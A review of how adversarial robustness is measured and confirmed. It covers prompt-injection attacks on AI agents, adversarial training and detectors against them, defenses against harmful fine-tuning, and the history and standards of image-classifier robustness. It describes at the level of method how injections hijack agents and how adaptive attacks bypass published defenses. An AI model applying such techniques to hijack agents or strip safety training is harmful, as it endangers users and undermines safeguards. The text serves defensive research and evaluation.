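Scoring is also harder than for image classifiers, whose answers can be checked against a label. Deciding whether a paragraph is harmful takes judgement, and most jailbreak studies leave that to another language model, the *judge*. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is harmless. They add that attackers can cause a judge to misclassify replies, and that a defense that filters its output with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect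 score while letting through all the harmful replies that the judge misses.

Prompt injections are easier to score because the attacker wants a specific action, such as a bank transfer. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The measured rate is a lower bound on the true risk, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness. The counterpart of clean accuracy is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Neither number is very informative alone, since an agent that refuses every task can't be hijacked but also completes no tasks.

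### Training on text and on internal activations

Adversarial training against prompt injection usually works as follows:

1. An automated tool generates injections against the unprotected model, and the developers keep the ones that work.
2. The developers plant these injections in practice tasks and mix in some clean tasks.
3. They train the model on the mixture, by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning.

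In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy what it did on the same task without the injection. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the task itself and receives the reward

$$r = u\,(1-a)$$

where u is 1 if the agent completes the user's task and a is 1 if it carries out the injected one. Otherwise they are 0, so the agent earns the reward only by finishing its work and ignoring the injection.

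PGD training attacks the current model at every step, but this procedure often collects all its attacks in advance. He and colleagues acknowledge that a single round of attacks can't reveal weaknesses that appear only in the hardened model.

The other approach alters the numbers that a network computes from the text, either its internal activations or an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents a passage's meaning. These numbers vary continuously, so developers can limit the size of the change and follow gradients, as they would with pixels. But the altered numbers may not correspond to any text an attacker could write.

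### When more training attacks gave a weaker agent

Zorz reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (November 2026) that agents retrained on a larger collection of injections were easier to hijack in three of four tests. The result comes from He and colleagues, who ran two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small model, PISmith succeeded on 68.8% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.4% and collected 4,282.

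They then trained agents on each collection and tested them on 40 other tasks with three attacks not used in training. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful attack hijacked. The last column covers a third tool, which He and colleagues built themselves.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | New tool's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
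| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Only the first row shows a large gap between RL-Hammer and PISmith. In the other three rows, the difference is one or two tasks, and on Llama the two collections were almost the same size (1,671 and 1,783 injections). Even the first row's gap of eight tasks, or 20 points, is about as large as the margin of error for two independent samples of 40. The agent trained on PISmith's collection also completed more ordinary tasks (60.8% versus 54.6%), so the agent trained on RL-Hammer's may have been harder to hijack partly because it got less done.

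The likely explanation is that the attack tools generate many near-duplicates. Once a tool finds a strategy that works, it can keep earning reward by reusing it across tasks. Both tools include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a reworded copy counts as a new attack. An agent trained on thousands of such copies learns to resist a few strategies and remains vulnerable to the rest. Croce and Hein suspected a similar problem with the older L1 attack on images.

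To check this, He and colleagues had a language model describe the strategy behind each successful injection, then condensed the descriptions into a list of recurring strategies. A model graded, from 0 to 1, how well the list accounted for a family of attacks that the tools had not produced. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 early in the run, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. The new tool, which earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy not yet on the list, reached about 0.60.

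The new tool's collections were the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, and they produced the most robust agents in all four settings, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. But He and colleagues have not validated the grading model against human judgements, and they don't claim that poor coverage of strategies is the only cause of the difference.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks on trained agents

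The complete method, also called PIPETTE, adds a training stage that teaches the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. He and colleagues compared it with two earlier trained defenses, Meta-SecAlign (2025) and SecOPD (2026). They trained PIPETTE on one benchmark, AgentDyn, and tested all the models on another, AgentDojo, which has different tasks but some of the same tools.

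The fixed attacks in the table come from five families and cover 420 tasks each. The adaptive attack is an automated search that makes up to 248 attempts, revising its injection after each failure. It uses the same 40 tasks as above. All figures are percentages.

| Model and defense | Fixed attacks, success | Adaptive attack, success | Clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 13.5 | 17.5 | 40.2 |
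| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta-SecAlign | 0.8 | 12.5 | 29.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 0.4 | 2.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, none | 17.7 | 70.0 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecOPD | 0.5 | 30.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PIPETTE | 0.5 | 5.0 | 92.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 47.3 | 92.5 | 50.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, PIPETTE | 2.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 |

SecOPD and PIPETTE look equally good under fixed attacks, but the adaptive search succeeds in 12 of 40 cases against SecOPD and two against PIPETTE. The two attack columns use different tasks, and Zorz notes that the 40 cases are known weak spots, which simple attacks had already exploited on an unprotected Qwen3-4B. Part of the rise between the columns therefore reflects harder tasks.

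PIPETTE's low rates are good evidence that its protection extends beyond the attacks it trained on. But its developers ran these tests, and the search adapts only to the agent's behaviour. Nobody has yet designed an attack specifically for PIPETTE, and attacks tailored to a particular defense have broken many image defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated twelve published defenses for language models and found that stronger adaptive attacks could bypass them.

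### A detector trained with several seeds

In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) trained a small classifier and left the agent's own model unchanged. Before the agent reads a document, the classifier checks each sentence and deletes any that look like planted instructions. Its inputs are the sentence's embedding and how much the embedding of the whole text, including the user's request, changes when the sentence is removed.

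They tested this detector and ten other defenses on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. The table gives attack success rates in % for some of them, before the new detector had any adversarial training.

| Defense | AgentDojo, fixed | AgentDojo, adaptive | AgentDyn, fixed | AgentDyn, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 35.1 |
| PIGuard | 0.0 | 26.7 | 4.2 | 17.8 |
| DataFilter | 12.8 | 33.8 | 22.4 | 31.8 |
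| PromptLocate | 43.8 | 21.0 | 47.2 | 33.6 |
| New detector | 0.0 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 8.6 |

PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on AgentDojo but failed against more than a quarter of the adaptive ones. The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one against PromptLocate and when there was no defense. Because adaptive attacks are not always stronger, a fair estimate has to use at least the higher of the two success rates.

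Liu and colleagues then compared two forms of adversarial training for the detector, one that changes the embeddings of malicious sentences within an L∞ budget and one that uses paraphrases written by a language model. They varied the weight of these examples in training and averaged the results over three training seeds. The top row repeats the results for the detector without adversarial training. Figures are percentages, and success is the adaptive attack's success rate.

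| Adversarial examples, weight | AgentDojo, clean tasks | AgentDojo, success | AgentDyn, clean tasks | AgentDyn, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 8.0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| Embeddings, 0.1% | 58.3 | 7.6 | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| Embeddings, 1% | 49.4 | 4.2 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| Paraphrases, 1% | 50.5 | 3.8 | 26.1 | 6.5 |
| Embeddings, 5% | 44.0 | 2.1 | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Paraphrases, 5% | 41.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.6 |

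At a weight of 1%, adversarial training roughly halved the attack success rate on AgentDojo and lowered ordinary performance by seven or eight points. The two forms of training did about equally well. Training on altered embeddings can therefore protect against attacks that use real text, even though those embeddings may not correspond to any possible sentence.

AgentDyn is a better test of generalization than AgentDojo, because Liu and colleagues built the training data from AgentDojo examples. On AgentDyn, robustness improved less and task completion fell much more. At a weight of 0.1%, more attacks succeeded and the model completed fewer of the user's tasks. At 5%, most attacks failed, but so did most of the user's tasks.

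The detector can also be made to delete more sentences without further training, by lowering its threshold. On AgentDyn, this gave a success rate of 6.9%, with 18.3% of clean tasks completed. Adversarial training with paraphrases at 1% did better on both measures, so it provides a benefit that a stricter threshold does not.

### A ranking that changed with the seed

In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who have a model's weights and can fine-tune it on harmful examples. Their defense, BECON, applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights. During training, it simulates a small step of harmful fine-tuning and penalizes the model if that step makes harmful answers more likely. Another part of the penalty distorts the loss surface to slow further harmful training.

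In their first comparison, the rival method RepNoise did better in some settings. They reran the two settings with the largest gaps using three seeds. The table gives the percentage of answers that a moderation model flagged as harmful after the attack.

| Attack setting | Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 epochs | RepNoise | 15.7 | 44.4 | 36.9 | 32.3 |
| 20 epochs | BECON | 27.5 | 24.6 | 24.6 | 25.6 |
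| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.6 | 46.2 | 42.2 | 32.7 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.3 | 33.1 | 32.9 | 33.4 |

With the first seed alone, RepNoise led by 12 and 25 points in the two settings. Averaged over three seeds, BECON led by seven points in the first setting and the two methods were practically tied in the second. RepNoise varied so much between seeds that three runs can't establish a seven-point lead either. The clearest result is RepNoise's instability, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points compared with less than two for BECON.

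The choice of settings to rerun also favours BECON, because a method with widely varying results will tend to look worse when only its best scores are rerun. RepNoise also led in two other settings, by 6.9 and 2.4 points, but Nguyen and colleagues did not rerun those or the settings where BECON led. Under the longest attack, 100 epochs, both methods left more than half of the answers harmful, so they delay this kind of attack but do not prevent it.

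### What carries over from image classifiers

Evaluations of adversarially trained language models, like those of image models, need adaptive attacks, several seeds and a separate measure of ordinary performance. Image research has tools that researchers can't yet match for text.

The most obvious obstacle to comparing results is the lack of a shared attack budget. The number of attempts could partly substitute for one, but studies set very different limits. He et al. allowed about 250 attempts per task, while the adaptive attack used by Liu et al. revised each injection over six rounds. Both papers report an adaptive success rate on AgentDojo, but the two rates are not comparable.

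Language models also have no counterpart to AutoAttack. AgentDojo provides common tasks, but each group chooses its own attacks and often its own model to run them. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), automated attacks did worse than human experts and usually fell well short of complete success even against undefended models. Automated attacks are improving, and the search in the PIPETTE tests hijacked an undefended GPT-OSS-20B on 37 of 40 tasks. It succeeded on only seven with an undefended Llama-3.1-8B, so a low attack success rate after training is weaker evidence of protection for that model.

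Certificates are harder to transfer. Liu and colleagues suggest that certified robustness methods could apply to embeddings. Such a certificate would cover every embedding within a given distance of the original, but a paraphrase with the same meaning could be farther away.

Outsiders may also be unable to repeat a test on the same model. Rando and colleagues note that companies often update closed models without announcing it, so a later attack may fail because the model has changed. With a published image classifier, anyone can attack the same weights years later, as researchers have done with the 2017 PGD model.

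## When a robustness claim counts as confirmed

No public body or professional association decides whether a model is as robust as its developers report. The maintainers of RobustBench come closest because they rerun the attacks themselves, but they vouch only for the score, not the method behind it. Agencies, conferences and researchers have each described part of what good evidence requires.

### What official documents require

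The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning systems and defenses against them. In the March 2025 edition, NIST (2025) says that researchers have often published defenses after weak tests, and that stronger attacks then broke them. It calls for tests with strong adaptive attacks and lists three classes of defense that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification. A NIST bulletin describes the guidelines as voluntary. They don't specify what robust accuracy a model must reach, who should run the attacks or how strong the attacks must be.

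The European Union's AI Act is binding, but vaguer. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies. Researchers treat adversarial examples as a robustness issue, but the Act puts them under cybersecurity and requires developers to take measures against them "where appropriate". Developers must also declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't explicitly require them to include accuracy under attack.

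The article does not specify a test. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and European standards bodies are drafting standards to fill in the details. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning research, partly to inform that work. The requirement does not apply until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. Without an agreed threat model and test, nobody can tell from a robust accuracy of 44% or 74% whether a system meets the requirement.

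### The 2019 checklist

Researchers have been more specific. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a checklist from mistakes that had sunk earlier defenses. Its main demands on developers are:

- State a precise threat model, including the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, no experiment could contradict the claim.
- Attack the complete defense adaptively, on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works. A defense may keep a small secret, as encryption does with its keys, but only if the secret is easy to replace and attackers can't work it out from the model's answers.
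- Release the code and the same weights that the paper tested.
- Report clean accuracy as well as accuracy under attack.
- Check that the attacks behave sensibly. A larger budget should break more images, but doubling the number of steps should not.

Testing with a very large perturbation budget catches many broken tests. An L∞ budget of half the pixel range is enough to turn any image grey, so accuracy has to fall to the level of guessing. If a CIFAR-10 model still scores 40% at that budget, the attack has failed, and its results at 8/255 can't be trusted either.

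Attackers must also stay within the threat model that the developers stated. An L∞ attack on a model whose developers claim only L2 robustness may be useful research, but Carlini and colleagues don't count it as a break.

They also warn readers not to use the list as a scorecard, because its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest defenses, including the PGD model of Mądry and colleagues, fail to satisfy them all. No item concerns repeated training, so a paper can satisfy the list with a single run and a single seed, even if the reported gain is smaller than the usual difference between seeds.

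### Repeated, reproduced and replicated

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computing research, has terms for results that someone has obtained again. The table below gives the definitions from its *Artifact Review and Badging*, and the last column applies them to robustness.

| Term | Who obtains the result again | With what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
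| Repeatability | The same team | Its own setup | The developers rerun their attack |
| Reproducibility | An independent group | The authors' code, data or models | Outsiders rerun the released training code |
| Replicability | An independent group | Materials it developed itself | Outsiders write new training code from the paper |

Reproduction and replication are easy to confuse, partly because ACM swapped its definitions of them. It did so to match usage in other sciences but left old badges unchanged, according to *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). A paper with a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore passed the test now called reproduction.

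Some conferences offer badges after a committee has run the authors' software. In its guidelines for this process, cTuning (2020) invites authors to list the software, hardware and data they used, the key results, and the steps for checking them. Reviewers then work with the authors to evaluate the material. According to sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, a page for systems conferences, reviewers award "Results Reproduced" if they get results consistent with the paper's main claims, within an allowed tolerance.

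The checks for these badges would catch missing files and some undocumented settings, but not a weak attack. SOAR could well have earned a badge, since its score held up over three training runs, but the score then collapsed under a better attack. Re-attack fits ACM's terms badly because ACM awards a badge for getting the same number again, and a new attack is meant to produce a lower one. ACM also expects a result to be reproduced "with stated precision", which is missing from a paper that reports one number from one run.

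### How much evidence is enough

Croce and colleagues argue that AutoAttack, the standard attack suite in RobustBench, accurately estimates the robustness of most models once the benchmark excludes designs that merely obstruct attacks. They invite adaptive attacks on the doubtful cases. Results for 11 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard offer some support. Their developers tested them with both AutoAttack and MultiTargeted, and adding MultiTargeted lowered their scores by at most 0.13 points.

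That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. MultiTargeted targets each wrong class in turn, much like one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and Carlini and colleagues warn that adding nearly identical attacks achieves little. Researchers have also developed attacks on the same few public models for years, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks may have become overfitted to those models. Still, nothing in the record suggests that AutoAttack is very inaccurate for models with plain adversarial training, though it is hard to decide which models count as plain. MeanSparse adds only one operation to an adversarially trained network, and that was enough to make AutoAttack's result misleading.

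Others trust only adaptive attacks, which are designed for the defense being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without them "of very limited utility", because claiming robustness means claiming that no attack will work, and existing attacks were built for existing defenses. They ask developers to run adaptive attacks on their own work. The case for requiring outside testers comes from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which outsiders broke thirteen defenses whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. The outsiders looked for possible weaknesses in each paper, studied the source code, and usually designed a new loss function, which they revised after each failed attempt.

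This standard depends on outside evaluations, which often don't happen. RobustML, an earlier website, relied entirely on them, and Croce and colleagues report that it received too few to give a full picture of the field. Readers then can't tell a defense that nobody has attacked from one that has withstood months of attacks. Outsiders also make mistakes. For example, the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" exceeded the budget.

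A third group accepts only certificates, since a stronger attack could still lower any attack-based score. For example, one older RobustBench entry scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its developers have proved a lower bound of 32.24%, so no future attack within the budget can reduce its score by more than 0.4 points. The leaderboard's top model has no comparable proven bound.

But that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, about the same accuracy as the PGD model has under the strongest known attacks. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available but point out that a proof covers particular test images, not the next image the system will see. Someone who needs a guaranteed minimum still needs a certificate. Requiring one as a general standard for progress, though, would have ruled out adversarial training as unproven, even though years of attacks have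 only slightly reduced its measured robustness.

### The record of one model

Researchers have been attacking the PGD model for longer than almost any other defense. In the original paper, Madry and colleagues reported 50.0% accuracy under the seven-step attack they had used in training and 45.8% under a 20-step version. In July 2017, Madry, Makelov and colleagues invited anyone to attack a network trained with the same method (*CIFAR10 challenge*, 2017).

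The organisers released the training code and architecture but kept the weights secret. They published a digital fingerprint of the weights file to show that they would not swap the network later. Entrants submitted altered versions of the 10,000 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels, and the organisers checked this limit with a script before running the network. No outside entry made the black-box table, where the organisers' own attack reduced the network's accuracy to 63.39%. After they released the weights in December, a standard PGD attack reduced it to 47.04%.

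| Date | Attack | Run by | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | PGD images from another robust network, weights secret | The organisers | 63.39 |
| December 2017 | PGD, 20 steps, weights public | The organisers | 47.04 |
| August 2018 | Same, with 10 random restarts | Tianhang Zheng | 45.21 |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | Tianhang Zheng | 44.71 |
| October 2019 | MultiTargeted | Gowal and colleagues | 44.03 |
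| March 2020 | AutoAttack | Croce and Hein | 44.04 |

The 47.04% and the paper's 45.8% probably come from different training runs, since the challenge network has a clean accuracy of 87.14% and the paper's had 87.3%. The first figure is therefore not a correction of the second. Better white-box attacks have lowered the challenge network's score by three points in total, and more than half of that drop came from just restarting the original attack ten times.

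Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why restarts help and how to do better. PGD usually climbs towards whichever wrong class is closest at the moment. Suppose that brightening an image favours one wrong class, but never by enough to change the answer, while darkening it favours another until that class wins. If half of all random starts lead towards the bright dead end, two starts find the successful change only 75% of the time. MultiTargeted instead runs a separate attack for each wrong class t, maximising

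$$L_t = z_t - z_y$$

where z_t is the logit of that class and z_y the logit of the correct one. In the example, it succeeds every time. Gowal and colleagues prove that for linear models it always finds a successful change if one exists, provided that it tries every wrong class and the permitted changes form a convex set, as they do under the usual norms. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks.

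In April 2026, RobustBench still listed an accuracy of 44.04%, which is one more correct image in 10,000 than under the MultiTargeted attack six years earlier. The results also fit the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that attacks using only gradients would not do much better than PGD.

Plain PGD adversarial training has also worked for several groups that trained other networks at the same budget. Under AutoAttack, De Palma's seven-layer network scored 41.6%, a ResNet-18 trained by Pang and colleagues scored 48.5%, and the early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues scored 53.4%. None is an exact replication, because the groups changed the network or the training schedule. But ordinary training gives about 0%, so these results confirm the main effect.

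Robustness under one threat model may not carry over to others. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) attacked the Madry team's handwritten-digit model with L1 changes a few months after the original paper. It also reports attempts to retrain that model with L∞ budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, which failed above the original setting of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a later L∞-trained network kept only 6.3% accuracy under L1 attacks, and another kept 1.0% against an attacker who could also bend or recolour the image.

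| Claim about CIFAR-10 | Threat model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The challenge network scores 47.04% | L∞, 8/255, white-box | Corrected to 44.03% |
| The recipe makes networks much more robust | Same | Confirmed by retraining |
| The network's true robust accuracy is close to 44% | Same | Plausible, but no proof |
| The protection extends to L1 changes, bending and recolouring | Wider | False for similar networks, and not claimed in the paper |

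### Five conditions

The PGD model's history and the failures of other defenses suggest five conditions for calling a claim confirmed:

1. **The claim states its threat model.** This rules out claims that no attack could contradict, and it lets everyone see when an attack has broken the rules.
2. **The developers have released the tested weights and working code.** Hidden weights can flatter a model, as the 16-point drop on the day of their release showed for the PGD model. Missing code deters attackers. The team that re-evaluated a batch of 2018 defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, according to Carlini and colleagues.
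3. **Outsiders have attacked the model adaptively and within the budget.** This guards against gradient masking, which inflated DiffPure's score by more than 20 points. For plain adversarial training, an independent AutoAttack run is a reasonable substitute.
4. **Another group has retrained the method with several seeds.** This guards against lucky runs and undocumented details. The gain also has to be larger than the margin of error.
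5. **If the claim is general, the model has withstood held-out attacks.** This guards against protection that ends at the training threat model. MultiRobustBench is one ready-made test.

The fifth condition matters most for claims about security in practice. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images without optimising anything. A robustness score for L∞ changes of 8/255 is weak evidence that a detector can withstand such edits.

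None of the existing standards covers all five. The 2019 checklist leaves out retraining and lets developers run the attacks themselves. ACM's badges can cover retraining but don't require a new attack. NIST asks for adaptive attacks but doesn't specify who should run them, and the AI Act doesn't go into this detail.

Not every claim has to meet every condition. If developers say only that one released network scores 74% under L∞ attacks, the claim can be confirmed without retraining the network. Someone does have to retrain it if the developers credit the score to a new method. Training the largest networks several times may cost too much, but the developers can test the method on a smaller network with several seeds and present the large network's score as a fact about that network alone.

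The PGD recipe meets the first four conditions fairly well, although the evidence on seeds comes from different groups' runs rather than a systematic test. The fifth condition doesn't apply to its L∞ claim. New claims usually meet at most the first two conditions initially. For instance, the oscillatory network of Habibi and colleagues has a stated budget and public code, but its 76.63% is unconfirmed because no outside group has attacked it yet.
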